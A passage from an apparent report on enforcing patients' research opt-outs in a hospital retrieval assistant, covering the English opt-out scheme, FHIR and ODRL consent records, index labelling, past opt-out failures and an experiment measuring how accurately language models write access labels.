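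The government announced on 16 November that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029 (Good Law Project, *WIN*, 2026). According to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026), a new tender will start in late 2027. Changing the supplier does not settle what the opt-out covers, because the next supplier's software will presumably also schedule operations and plan services.

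A hospital could easily repeat the mistake with an assistant. If its managers classify the assistant as a care tool because most questions concern treatment, every planning question will also count as care. They have to classify each use of the assistant instead.

### Training a model on records: Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled system for approved researchers. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, or roughly 175 events per person.

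Training a model like this is not direct care, even if it improves care later, so whether the opt-out applied depends on whether the data identify people. NHS England described the data as de-identified. If the data met the anonymisation standard, the opt-out did not apply, and patients who had opted out could not use it to keep their records out of the training data.

The project stopped over a different restriction. Its data included GP records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. The joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that the records were being used to train an AI model. NHS England paused the work, as Digital Health reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was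 using the data "beyond its scope", and the committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator, according to RCGP (2025).

NHS England's case study describes the project's aim as predicting health outcomes following the pandemic, and mentions plans to expand to uses "beyond COVID-19-related research". By that account, the work so far was Covid research and so within scope. The GPs' worry is still easy to understand, because a model trained on hospital admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions can predict heart attacks as readily as Covid complications, even if it was trained for a narrow purpose.

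medConfidential, a group that campaigns on medical privacy, pressed the question of identifiability. In a complaint to the regulator, medConfidential (2025) reported NHS England's position to be that the project's processing involved no personal data at all, which would mean that patients had no data protection rights over it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) maintains that the data remained personal, and asserts that the regulator and the researchers now agree. The group is a party to the dispute, and the investigation report does not seem to be public. Its underlying argument is sound, though. When a record links all of a person's events, anyone who recognises one unusual event can read the rest.

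In July 2025 NHS England still listed the project as paused. The researchers published a preprint in August 2026, but medConfidential reports that no checked results had left the secure environment before the pause. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a new government direction in 2026 allowed the Covid-only GP data to be used for other purposes. A use that would have broken the Covid-only condition in 2025 may therefore be lawful now, even if no patient has changed their mind.

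### Other legal systems

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The article also treats scientific research with suitable safeguards as compatible, so purpose limitation alone is not a research opt-out. The GDPR is stricter about consent. In *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain that researchers can't rely on consent to unspecified future research with health data and have to narrow it to particular areas and questions. A stored field reading "agrees to research" would be too vague.

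The scheme most similar to England's is in the European Health Data Space, which Regulation 2025/327 created for sharing health records across the EU. Article 71 gives people a right to opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, and it applies from 26 March 2029. The right depends on the purpose and has no condition like section 251, though member states may let public bodies use opted-out data for some public-interest purposes. The regulation also lists training AI systems as a secondary use. Researchers normally receive anonymised data, and a permit lasts at most ten years, though Rothstein and colleagues note that it can be renewed for another ten.

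In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule has no national research opt-out. A hospital generally needs either the patient's signed authorisation or a review board's waiver to use an identifiable record for research. The authorisation need not have an end date. Researchers may use de-identified records without telling the patient. HIPAA's test for audit depends on purpose, so a hospital may study its own quality of care as part of its operations if producing generalisable knowledge is not the primary aim.

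Germany's data protection authorities addressed retrieval-augmented generation in guidance published in October 2025. They concluded that it can help considerably with privacy compliance, according to Kaufmann and Eisenmenger in *LLMs with retrieval-augmented generation*. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger also warn that it can bring more personal data into a system and send them to outside parties. One clear advantage of the design is that a hospital can withhold a stored document from a particular answer, which it could not do with something the model had learned in training.

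### What software can decide

Much of the English checklist consists of lookups, and software does those well if somebody keeps the entries correct. The rest calls for judgement.

| Question | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Has the patient opted out? | Software, from the patient's NHS number |
| Has the patient consented to this study? | Software, if the consent record names the study |
| Does the project have section 251 approval, and does a waiver apply? | Software, from a register of projects |
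| Is the programme on the list of exemptions? | Software, from the current list |
| Does this kind of use count as direct care? | A person, once for each kind of use |
| Are the data anonymous to this recipient? | A person, after testing |
| Does an overriding public interest justify disclosure? | A person, in each case |

People can make most of these rulings before a doctor asks the assistant a question. For example, a hospital's data protection staff could decide that the ward's steroid audit is care, record the decision and its legal basis in a register, and let the assistant look it up. Cases of overriding public interest are the exception, because NHS Digital expects clinicians and managers to decide them individually.

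The entries need review dates because the exemption list changes, waivers can end, and the scheme itself may change. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports a public consultation in which 77% of the core participants, 106 of whom stayed to the end, wanted to abolish the opt-out for planning and keep it for research. The participants also found planning and research hard to tell apart. If the government followed their advice, every hospital that had filed the two under one heading would have to separate them. The participants also worried about "definition creep", in which exemptions gradually widen for weaker and weaker reasons. A dated register would at least make any such widening visible.

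A register also simplifies the ward doctor's request for similar cases. The doctor's paper has no entry in the register, so the assistant can refuse to search records for it without working out whether the opt-out applies. The doctor can then ask the data protection staff to register the project, and they can decide on its legal basis. This only works if the assistant has the correct purpose for the request.

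## Recording a choice so that software can apply it

An assistant has to compare the approved uses in a register with Mrs Dunne's own choice. Software can apply that choice only if somebody has turned it into a consent record.

### What the record has to hold

The record has to identify the person, the data that the choice covers, and the purposes that the person allows or refuses. It also needs dates. Without a start date, an auditor can't tell whether a search made for research last May violated the patient's choice or came before it. If the patient changes her mind, the hospital should mark the old record as inactive rather than delete it, because the auditor may need to know which choice was in force on a given day.

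The record should also link back to its source, usually a form, in case the patient and the hospital later disagree about what she chose. Mainzelliste, a German open-source program for managing patient identities and consent, stores a scan of the signed form and links it to the coded record. It also connects each checkbox on the form to the rule it represents (Tremper, Brenner and colleagues, *Mainzelliste*, 2025).

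### Mrs Dunne's opt-out as a FHIR record

HL7, an international standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. FHIR includes a format for consent records. HL7's *Resource Consent*, a draft for the next version of the standard, sets out the fields and how software should read them. A simplified record for Mrs Dunne, with invented dates, might look like this:

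| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| status | active | The choice is in force |
| subject | Mrs Dunne's patient number | Whose data the choice covers |
| grantor | Mrs Dunne | Who made the choice |
| controller | The hospital | Who has to enforce it |
| date | 3 March 2026 | When she made it |
| period | From 3 March 2026, no end date | When it applies |
| sourceReference | Link to her opt-out form | Where the record came from |
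| verification | Confirmed with Mrs Dunne, 3 March 2026 | Who checked it, and when |
| decision | permit | The default answer |
| provision: purpose | HRESCH (healthcare research) | The exception to the default |

A provision is an exception to the decision above it. Since the default is "permit", a request that matches the provision gets "deny". The record lists no particular documents, so it covers all her data.

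The ward doctor's treatment question has the code TREAT, which doesn't match the exception, so the answer is "permit". The researcher's request for trial candidates has the code HRESCH and gets "deny". The ward doctor's request for similar cases also gets "deny", provided the system has given it the research code. "Permit" means only that Mrs Dunne has not objected, so the hospital's other rules still apply.

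Provisions can contain further provisions, and each level reverses the one above. If Mrs Dunne agrees to join one heart study, the hospital can put a provision naming the study team inside the research provision. The record then permits use in general but denies research, except by that team.

Small mistakes in the structure can change the rule. A request needs to match only one of the provisions listed side by side, but it must meet every condition within that provision. If a programmer adds "researchers" as the people covered by Mrs Dunne's research provision, thinking this makes it clearer, the provision applies only when the purpose is research and the person asking is a researcher. The ward doctor is not a researcher, so the request for the paper is allowed.

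Purpose codes have a similar problem. HL7's full list arranges 63 codes in a purpose tree, with narrower purposes under broader ones. Clinical trial research, for example, has its own code under healthcare research. In the draft, a permission also covers the codes below it, and a refusal also covers the codes above it. This rule makes sense for HL7's example, levels of confidentiality, because a person who may not see restricted data should not see very restricted data either. But if the rule were applied literally to purposes, a refusal of research would not cover clinical trial research. The researcher could then get Mrs Dunne's passage if the system gave the request the narrower code. A hospital should make a refusal of a purpose cover the codes below it as well.

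The hospital could instead record the choice as an "only for" rule, with "deny" as the default and treatment as the exception. A sample record in IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, a guide to using the standard, has this form and allows treatment, payment and healthcare operations. The two forms can lead to different results when a doctor asks one question for both care and a paper. If the system applies an exception when either purpose matches it, the system refuses the question under Mrs Dunne's "not for research" record but allows it under the "only for treatment" record.

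### What the record cannot express

Mrs Dunne opted out of research and planning, but the table contains only research. HL7's short list of general purposes has nine codes, and none is for planning. The nearest is probably healthcare operations. PopMedNet's *Purpose of Use*, a guide that reproduces HL7's definitions, describes it as covering administrative and contractual activities related to providing care. Adding that code would block planning, but also a lot of routine administration that the opt-out doesn't cover. The standard lets a hospital add its own code for planning, but another hospital's software would not recognise it.

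The record also has no standard field for the legal basis of a request. A provision can set conditions on who is asking, what they want to do, which data they want, when and why, but not on whether a study relies on section 251 approval, which decides whether the English opt-out applies. The hospital could add a private field for this, but it seems simpler to look up the project in the register first and consult the consent record only if the opt-out applies.

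The record also cannot establish that a question is for research. HL7 leaves enforcement outside the scope of the consent format, so a hospital can store valid consent records that none of its software checks.

Some guides based on FHIR leave purpose out of the consent record. HL7's American guide, *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)*, prohibits limits by purpose in the record and requires all such rules to be in a separate policy. HL7's *StructureDefinition FASTConsent* does not cover research consents. The sample opt-out in a draft national guide for the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform refuses disclosure without mentioning a purpose. If Mrs Dunne's hospital copied that sample, the record could also keep her data from a specialist treating her elsewhere. A product whose supplier says it "supports FHIR Consent" may therefore be unable to record a research opt-out.

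### Two other formats

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for writing rules about the use of any digital item. A rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty, and it can have constraints. Mrs Dunne's choice would be a prohibition on using her record, with the constraint that the purpose is research. A policy can specify that prohibitions override permissions when they conflict, in which case the doctor's mixed question would be refused.

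ODRL covers some things that a FHIR provision does not. Its vocabulary has separate actions for indexing an item and for deriving something new from it, both of which an assistant does. It also has duties, so a policy could allow the ward doctor to use a passage on condition that the hospital later deletes the summary. But ODRL has no list of purposes, so two hospitals can both write "research" and mean different things unless they agree on a vocabulary. The two formats can be used together, since HL7 allows a consent record to point to an ODRL policy.

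The Data Use Ontology, from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), is a set of coded terms that describe how a dataset may be used in research. The broadest terms allow research in general, and narrower ones allow only health research or research on a named disease. Other terms add conditions, such as ethics approval or non-commercial use. A data archive labels each dataset with these terms, a researcher describes a project in the same terms, and software compares the two. A dataset labelled for research on heart disease would match a project on myocarditis but not one on asthma.

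This works well for data that patients have already agreed to share. It does not suit Mrs Dunne's opt-out, because the terms describe which research is allowed and provide no simple way to refuse all research. The ontology has a term for clinical care, but it is an addition to a research permission.

| | FHIR Consent | ODRL | Data Use Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | One patient's choice | Any digital item | A research dataset |
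| Where purposes come from | HL7's code list | Any vocabulary the parties agree on | Its own terms |
| "Not for research" | Exception to a default of "permit" | Prohibition with a purpose constraint | No direct equivalent |
| Duties after access | No field in a provision | Yes | A few, such as publishing results |

FHIR is the natural choice for Mrs Dunne's hospital, which probably uses it already. ODRL becomes more attractive if the hospital also wants rules for what the assistant produces from her data.

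### From a paper form to codes

Germany's Medical Informatics Initiative, a government programme that prepares hospital data for research, had to turn signed paper forms into records of this kind. It wrote a common consent form for university hospitals. *Towards a comprehensive and interoperable representation of consent-based data usage permissions* (Bild, Bialke and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with four sections, on clinical data, health insurance data, biological samples and permission to contact the patient again. The sections contain eight statements in total, and the patient answers yes or no to each.

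Bild and colleagues call each statement a module and give it separate codes for "valid", "not valid" and "unknown". A patient can therefore agree to the use of her clinical data and refuse the use of her insurance data, which a single "consented" field could not record. Each code refers to a particular version of the form, so later changes to the wording don't alter what earlier patients agreed to. If a patient withdraws from a module, the hospital adds a record with that module's "not valid" code.

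The same scheme can record permissions that come from law. Bild and colleagues cite a Bavarian act that lets hospital doctors use routine clinical data for research within their own hospital. Under a similar law, Mrs Dunne's ward doctor might not need her consent for the paper.

Consent records needed separate time limits for collecting data and for using it. Bialke, Geidel and colleagues (2022), in *A FHIR has been lit on gICS*, describe consent software that they supplied to 34 university hospitals for optional use. The consent is valid for 30 years, but hospitals may collect new medical data under it for only five. If a patient signed in January 2022, researchers could until January 2052 use a note written in 2025, but they could never use one written in 2028. The software checks these limits when somebody asks for the patient's status, so nobody has to change the record when a limit passes.

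The German form asks patients for consent, while England relies on an opt-out, and this difference matters most when a record is missing. A German hospital that loses a patient's form has no consent and should leave her out of the research. If her opt-out is lost in England, she looks the same as a patient who never opted out, and her data go to researchers.

### A copy with the data or a central list

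A hospital can attach a copy of Mrs Dunne's choice to her data, or keep the choice in one place and check it before each use. With an attached copy, whoever receives the data can see the limits, even if they have no connection to the hospital. But the copy will be out of date if she has changed her choice since it was made.

England uses a central list of the NHS numbers of people who have opted out. The UK Health Security Agency, which deals with infectious disease and other threats to public health, sets out its procedure in *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025):

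1. The agency selects the people whose data a project needs and puts their NHS numbers in a file.
2. It sends the file to an exchange service that NHS England runs.
3. The service compares the numbers with the central list.
4. It returns the numbers of the people who have not opted out.
5. The agency uses the returned list to decide whose data it can share, and provides the data within 20 days.

If the agency misses the deadline or plans several releases, it repeats the check. A patient who opts out the day after a check may still have her data released up to 20 days later, but no release should rely on a check more than 21 days old.

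An assistant's index is more like a series of releases than a single release. A hospital might build the index in January and let researchers search it until the summer. If the software copied each patient's choice into the index only in January, every search would use the January choices. Under the agency's rule, the hospital would have to check the choices again at least every 20 days.

Opt-outs across England rose by roughly 60,000 in four months of 2026, or about 500 a day. For a hospital whose records cover 1% of the population, that is about five a day. After six months without a new check, the hospital's index would still list about 900 people as available for research although they had opted out. With a check every 20 days, the number would never exceed about 100, and with a nightly check it would be about five.

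The better design stores only the patient's number with each passage and looks up her choice when a research question arrives. An opt-out then takes effect as soon as the hospital updates its list, and nobody has to rebuild the index. NHS England's exchange handles files of numbers, so it suits a nightly update better than a check for every question. The hospital would keep a local copy of the list for the assistant to check. Treatment questions don't need the check, because the opt-out never restricts them. If the list is unavailable, the hospital can stop research searches without delaying searches for treatment.

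A central check is harder when a patient's choices are spread over many hospitals. *Implementing informed consent in federated medical research* (Hampf, Pley and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a German project that combined data from 34 university hospitals. A patient's consent applied only at the hospital that collected it, but a withdrawal at one hospital applied at all of them. Staff passed on each withdrawal in six manual steps, mostly by phone and email. As of 2024, neither the hub that transferred the data nor the central database had enough information to check whether a transfer was lawful.

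Hampf and colleagues' blueprint adds a central consent registry. Before each transfer, the hub checks the registry to see whether the patient's consent covers the intended use, and the transfer stops if it doesn't. When a patient withdraws consent, the registry sends instructions to every site that holds her data and tracks which sites have carried them out. It stores coded choices under pseudonyms, while the signed forms stay at the hospitals. Hampf and colleagues also suggest using ODRL with a shared privacy vocabulary to compare consents from different projects.

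Nobody had built the registry as of May 2026. It would depend on each hospital reporting withdrawals promptly, and Hampf and colleagues acknowledge this might be a single point of failure.

### Getting the choice into the record

Patients can struggle to get a choice recorded. Alex Rosenblat, a researcher at the news organisation CalMatters, registered at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven US states to see whether she could opt out of sharing her data. Rosenblat (2026) notes in *Patients*, a guide for others who want to try, that opting out was sometimes simple.

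The Markup's *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing* (2026) describes the 26 steps, including a notary and a trip to Las Vegas, that a patient went through before she found out how to refuse data sharing at University Hospitals in Ohio. The hospital's terms offered her a way to refuse each of three uses of her data: sharing records through Epic, the company behind its patient portal; sharing them through a regional exchange; and using photos and recordings of her for any lawful purpose. She reports that the hospital still won't follow its own policy of letting patients refuse the use of photos and recordings.

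Most of these choices concern who receives the data rather than what they use it for, so they are not research opt-outs like England's, but the practical obstacles would be much the same. In May, The Markup (2026) reported on an online form that described a way to refuse but didn't link to the opt-out form, and ended with only one choice, "I accept".

Records can also contain a choice that the patient never made. Rosenblat had refused to let Phreesia, a company that runs patient forms, use her health data for marketing. When she asked the company to confirm this, it told her that she had consented, and it took 81 days to admit that she hadn't. She had kept her own records, which most patients probably don't. A link to the signed form would help in disputes like this.

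Some hospitals make opting out much easier than others. Duke Health's *Opt Out of Care Everywhere* takes patients through a few screens in the portal where they already read their results, so their choice can go straight into a database. UR Medicine's *Care Everywhere Refusal ("Opt-out")* is a form with a warning that data already shared will stay where they are. The patient has to post it, and somebody then has to type it in.

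### The opt-outs that never arrived

The worst failure of this kind in England affected patients who had done everything asked of them. Before the National Data Opt-Out, patients could register a "type 2 objection" with their GP to stop NHS Digital from sharing the confidential information it collected about them for purposes other than their own care. The practice's software recorded the objection and was supposed to send it to NHS Digital.

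Because of a coding error, SystmOne, a widely used system made by TPP, did not send on about 150,000 objections that patients had registered between March 2015 and June 2018. Doyle-Price (2018), the health minister who reported the failure to Parliament, said that NHS Digital had therefore shared these patients' data for clinical audits and research as though they had never objected. This lasted from April 2016, when NHS Digital began applying type 2 objections, until 26 June 2018.

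NHS Digital told the health department on 28 June, and the minister made her statement on 2 July. TPP and NHS Digital both apologised, and NHS Digital promised to write to every affected patient and to work with the recipient organisations to destroy the data where possible. It reported that the error had not affected anyone's care. That may be partly why the error lasted so long, since a doctor who can't open a record complains the same day, while patients can't easily tell that their data are in a study.

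NHS Digital might have found the error by comparing the number of objections practices recorded with the number it received. If SystmOne practices had recorded thousands in a month and NHS Digital had received none, the gap would have been obvious. NHS Digital could not have found the error by looking up any one patient, because its own list was wrong.

The new scheme had started a month earlier, on 25 May 2018. Patients now register their choice centrally, without going through a GP's software, and both the minister and NHS Digital said that this would prevent the same failure. It does remove the step that failed, but the choice still has to get from the central list to each hospital. A hospital with an assistant adds another step, from its copy of the list to the program that controls the search. If the nightly update stopped, researchers would still get answers and would see no sign of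 a problem.

A hospital can guard against this with fairly little effort. The assistant can refuse research searches whenever its copy of the list is more than a day or two old. Staff can also create a fictitious patient, record an opt-out for her, and each morning run a research search that should find her only if the opt-out is missing. If her name comes up, the hospital knows the same day that some step between recording the opt-out and applying it has failed.

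## Attaching the restriction to the right documents

An accurate opt-out list protects Mrs Dunne only if the assistant can tell which passages are about her. The indexing software separated the paragraph about her myocarditis from the letter's header, so the paragraph doesn't contain her name and its label has to link it to her.

### From patient number to passage

The hospital's record system already files the discharge letter under Mrs Dunne's patient number. The indexing program attaches that number to the letter, splits the letter into passages, and copies the number to each one. Common software does the copying by default. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building retrieval assistants, each passage inherits all the attributes of the document it came from, according to its *Node Parser Usage Pattern*.

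In England, NHS Digital's *Applying the national data opt-out* makes the NHS number the only identifier for registering and applying a choice. A hospital that uses its own patient numbers therefore needs an accurate table matching them to NHS numbers. NHS Digital's *Setting an opt-out* mentions that some people receive a new NHS number, and hospitals sometimes discover that two files belong to one patient. Someone then has to correct the number on the old passages, or the opt-out may no longer be applied to them.

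The label shouldn't hold a copy of the patient's choice, because a change of policy would then require updating every passage, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out. For example, Microsoft says that early test versions of its indexing software for SharePoint, a document-sharing system, copied each item's permissions only when they first indexed it. Later changes had no effect until somebody indexed the item again.

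NHS Digital's rules are another reason not to copy the patient's choice. Hospitals must not store the opt-out on a patient's record, and must not show it to clinicians unless that is essential for applying it. A search index might not count as a patient record, but an assistant that displayed "research opt-out" beside a passage on a ward doctor's screen would probably break the rule on showing it to clinicians.

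OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English GP records, already applies the opt-out when data is used. Researchers describe the data they need in a query language and have no direct access to the records. OpenSAFELY's *National data opt-outs* explains that the software that fetches the data includes or leaves out opted-out patients depending on the project's permission.

### Four awkward documents

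Copying one number to every passage works when a document concerns one patient and the record system has the right number, but many hospital documents fail at least one of these conditions.

Suppose a GP writes a single letter referring Mrs Dunne and her brother to a heart clinic, and the hospital files it under the brother's number. Every passage is then labelled with his number, including the one about her myocarditis. The researcher gets that passage because he hasn't opted out, even though she has. The label therefore must be able to list several people, and the assistant should release a passage for research only if none of them has opted out. This rule wrongly withholds information about the brother when a passage covers both patients. The indexing program can reduce the loss by splitting the letter where it turns from one patient to the other, but that won't help with a sentence like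 "both siblings have had an inflamed heart".

A family history raises a similar question. The record of Mrs Dunne's son might include the line "mother had myocarditis after cancer treatment". HHS, the US health department, treats a family history as information about the patient whose record it is in, so only that patient holds the privacy rights over it. The English scheme probably has the same result in practice, since it works by NHS number and a son's file would rarely contain his mother's. The passage would then carry only the son's number, and Mrs Dunne's opt-out wouldn't keep it from researchers. She might well object, because her reaction was rare enough for someone to recognise her. A hospital that wanted to protect her in this case would need its own rule.

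Ward meeting notes might mention "the lady in bed 4 whose heart settled on steroids" without giving her name or number. Passages from those notes then have no patient number to inherit, and a missing number won't match anyone on a list. If the assistant checks a list of people who have opted out, it therefore gives the researcher the passage, but if it checks a list of people who have *not* opted out, it withholds the passage. England's checking service returns the numbers of people who have not opted out, so the safer check is also easier to build.

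NHS Digital's rule is more lenient. If a number is missing, the hospital has to apply the opt-out only if it can find the number without disproportionate effort. A bed list would identify the lady in bed 4 in a minute, but thousands of old notes might not be worth tracing. NHS Digital also tells organisations not to re-identify patients whose details were deliberately removed, as can happen with IVF records. It seems better for an assistant to keep all unidentified notes out of research searches and leave them available for care.

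The opt-out also covers scanned pages, because NHS Digital's *Operational policy guidance document* applies it to paper and unstructured data as well as database entries. A scan can inherit the NHS number of the file it is in, even if no software can read the handwriting. The main danger is that somebody scanned the page into the wrong file. To check for this, text-recognition software can look for an NHS number on the page and compare it with the file's. The last digit of an NHS number is calculated from the other nine, so one misread digit gives an invalid number rather than another patient's. If the two numbers differ, somebody should look at the page before researchers can search it.

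UK Biobank, a large research collection, avoids most of these problems. Rothstein and colleagues explain that it takes only coded data about its participants' health, not letters or notes. A hospital could also limit research searches to coded data, but the code for myocarditis wouldn't show how the patient responded to steroids, which may be what the researcher wants to know.

### Describing a document and permitting its use

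A label can describe a passage, as "psychiatric note" does, or state a permission, as "not for research" does. HL7's *Security Labels* includes both kinds, with some codes marking sensitive subjects such as HIV and others naming a purpose or forbidding reuse. HL7 expects data to carry mostly descriptions, with purposes attached to requests and sets of results. A purpose code on a document can also be ambiguous, since it may record why somebody collected the data. If a programmer read "research" as a permission, the assistant could release one trial's data to researchers on any other trial.

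Descriptions depend on the content and on medical knowledge. *Simple definition of ABAC and #FHIR* (2024) gives the example of a drug that doctors had long prescribed for ordinary conditions. When they learned that it also helped with addiction, a prescription for it became sensitive information. Permissions depend on the patient's choices and the law.

Mrs Dunne's opt-out covers her whole record, so the assistant doesn't need to know what any passage is about. *Considerations for Implementing the SLS RI* (2026), a guide to software that labels health data by content, explains that such labels are unnecessary when a patient permits or refuses everything. They matter when a patient's choice covers only some subjects. The same site describes a patient who lets clinicians use most of her data for treatment, but wants her sexual health data to stay with her family doctor and be used only for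 treatment. Software then has to find the passages about sexual health, and her consent record determines who may use them.

No reader, human or machine, can work out a permission from the text alone. If two patients had the same reaction and their doctors described it in identical words, but only one patient opted out, the two paragraphs need different permissions. A permission can also change while the text stays the same. Mrs Dunne opted out on 3 March 2026, so her choice blocked research use of her letter on 4 March but not on 2 March. If a letter mentions a preference, such as "she would rather not be in any studies", that is only a reason to ask the patient and record her answer, since she may have changed her mind.

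*Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026) describes a system that stores topic labels separately from access permissions. Each of its 16,412 medical questions and answers is labelled with a topic, such as symptoms or treatment, and a separate database lists the topics each role may read. An administrator can therefore change a role's access without modifying any passage. However, the material is general medical information, so there are no patient choices for the system to apply.

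HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* warns that labels can themselves reveal information. Someone who sees "HIV" beside a hidden document learns what the label was meant to protect. The assistant should keep such labels out of its prompts and answers.

### Letting a model write the labels

Few hospitals could label all their notes by hand, so *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it. The paper starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. The theory does not supply these norms, so somebody has to write them.

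Thornton and colleagues put the norms in document labels and built a retrieval gate to apply them. It releases a document if the request passes these checks:

1. The requester has a role, such as nurse, and is acting in the setting where that role counts.
2. The role is on the document's access list.
3. If the document is about a person and its sensitivity tier requires it, the requester has an assigned relationship with that person.

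The tier is a descriptive label with seven levels, including "public", "clinical standard" and "clinical sensitive". The access list is a permission.

The test used an invented clinic with 105 documents of 21 types and 24 requesters, including doctors, nurses, patients and billing staff. Pairing every requester with every document gives 2,520 decisions. Thornton and colleagues wrote the labels by hand, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents to fit them. With these labels, the gate allowed 259 requests and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that the program works, but doesn't test whether the policy is good. Any later error must therefore come from a label.

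Thornton and colleagues then had models write the labels instead. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them with and without extended reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. The models received each document with its title, type and subject, along with definitions of the tiers and roles and some guidance, for example that only doctors may see mental health records. Each configuration labelled the whole set five times with identical instructions. All columns in the table except the last refer to the first run.

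| Configuration | Tier correct | Access list correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
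| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The tier scores are less impressive than they look, because in 19 of the 21 document types, every document of that type had the same tier. Someone with a list of each type's usual tier would have classified 100 of the 105 documents correctly without opening them, more than any model did. The models didn't have such a list. Most of their mistakes involved ordinary clinical and financial documents, and they placed nearly all the most sensitive clinical ones correctly.

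Thornton and colleagues restored one label field at a time to its handwritten value and found that every wrongful release came from errors in the access list. GPT-5.4 had the best score on tiers and the worst on access lists. It made few wrongful releases, but it refused 100 of the 259 requests that it should have allowed. The Anthropic models erred in the other direction, wrongly adding roles to the lists at least twice as often as they left roles out. Switching models would therefore change who could read a clinic's records.

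Some of these mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, since a single annotator wrote the correct answers. The repeated runs avoid this problem by comparing each model only with itself. Across five identical runs, between 13 and 124 of each model's 2,520 decisions changed, or about 0.5% to 5%. Opus 4.8 made 34 wrongful releases in one run and 57 in another. Some changes were more harmful than others. None of GPT-5.4's 40 unstable decisions concerned a document that the policy withheld, while nine of GPT-5.4-nano's 13 did. The Anthropic models ran with their default randomness and the OpenAI models with as little as possible, so the difference between the companies' models may come partly from these settings.

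Larger models were not reliably better, and extended reasoning made little difference to the accuracy of Opus 4.8's access lists. Majority voting over the five runs didn't help much either. It left Opus 4.8 with 33 wrongful releases, barely fewer than in its best single run, and Sonnet 5 with 66, more than in any of its single runs. Voting removes mistakes that vary at random, so the models must have repeated many of their mistakes across runs.

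A model wrote the synthetic documents to fit the labels, so it may have left clues that made the task easier. Thornton and colleagues checked for such clues, which should have raised accuracy in every tier. Instead, accuracy varied widely between tiers and fell to 48% on financial documents for one configuration. Any remaining clues would have helped the models, so clues can't explain the poor access lists.

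*Facts Without Rules* (2026) gives some idea of how much labelling error a system can tolerate. AI agents passed information to one another with labels stating who could receive it, and the researchers corrupted some of the labels. Leakage rose with the error rate and was clearly higher than with perfect labels once 20% were wrong. At 5%, the increase couldn't be distinguished from zero, but a patient whose own label is wrong could still have their information leaked.

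### Judging real disclosures

The second experiment in *Privacy Conductor* is closer to a consent decision, because each case included the purpose of the disclosure and any consent given. Thornton and colleagues used 214 information flows from American court cases about HIPAA, taken from an earlier benchmark. This experiment had no gate. Each model read the case and answered whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or did not apply.

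GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate model, matching the courts on 87.8% of the flows. But it classified 11 of the 20 prohibited flows as permitted. These errors are hard to see in the overall score because so few flows were prohibited. A program that never prohibited anything could score 90.7% by getting every other case right. Twenty cases are too few for a precise error rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Even a third would be far too high for a system that had to honour patients' refusals.

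### What the experiment leaves out

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton and colleagues used an invented clinic and assumed that everyone in it acted in good faith. They also treated each document as a whole with at most one subject, so the joint referral letter could not arise. They gave the models the subject's name, so the experiment did not test whether the models could work out whom a document concerns, which is the most important information in a label for an opt-out. The ward meeting note would also cause trouble, because the published procedure skips the relationship check for a clinical document with no recorded subject, so any doctor with the right role could open it.

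The gate also has no input for purpose, so it would release the document to Mrs Dunne's ward doctor whether the doctor was treating her or writing the paper. A separate "researcher" role would help only if the hospital could tell when the doctor had started acting as a researcher.

### Who should write which label

Thornton and colleagues propose that models draft the descriptive labels, accountable people approve the permissions, and the gate enforces the result. They have not tested this arrangement. It rightly leaves decisions about permissions to people, but at 30 seconds per document, approving a million documents separately would take one person about five years. A tired reviewer would also probably accept most of the drafts. *Simple definition of ABAC and #FHIR* reports that another approach, asking clinicians to label documents as they write them, has proved unworkable.

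People could instead approve rules for whole categories of documents. The 105 test documents had only nine different access lists, so the clinic's managers could approve those nine and decide which kinds of document each one covers. Software would then attach a list to each document based on a description of it. A wrong description would lead to the wrong access list, so staff would need to check samples, especially of the types that models tend to confuse. HL7's data segmentation guide also lets a label record who classified the content and the consent it rests on, so an auditor would know whom to ask.

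A research opt-out needs no approval of this kind, because the consent record already contains the patient's decision. A model shouldn't draft that part. It could be more useful for finding the people named in documents, for example by flagging a letter that mentions a second patient, or a scan whose name doesn't match its file. A clerk can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, but a missed name can expose a patient's history to researchers. The hospital should therefore set the model to err toward flagging too many documents, and measure how many names it still misses.

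## Establishing why a request is being made

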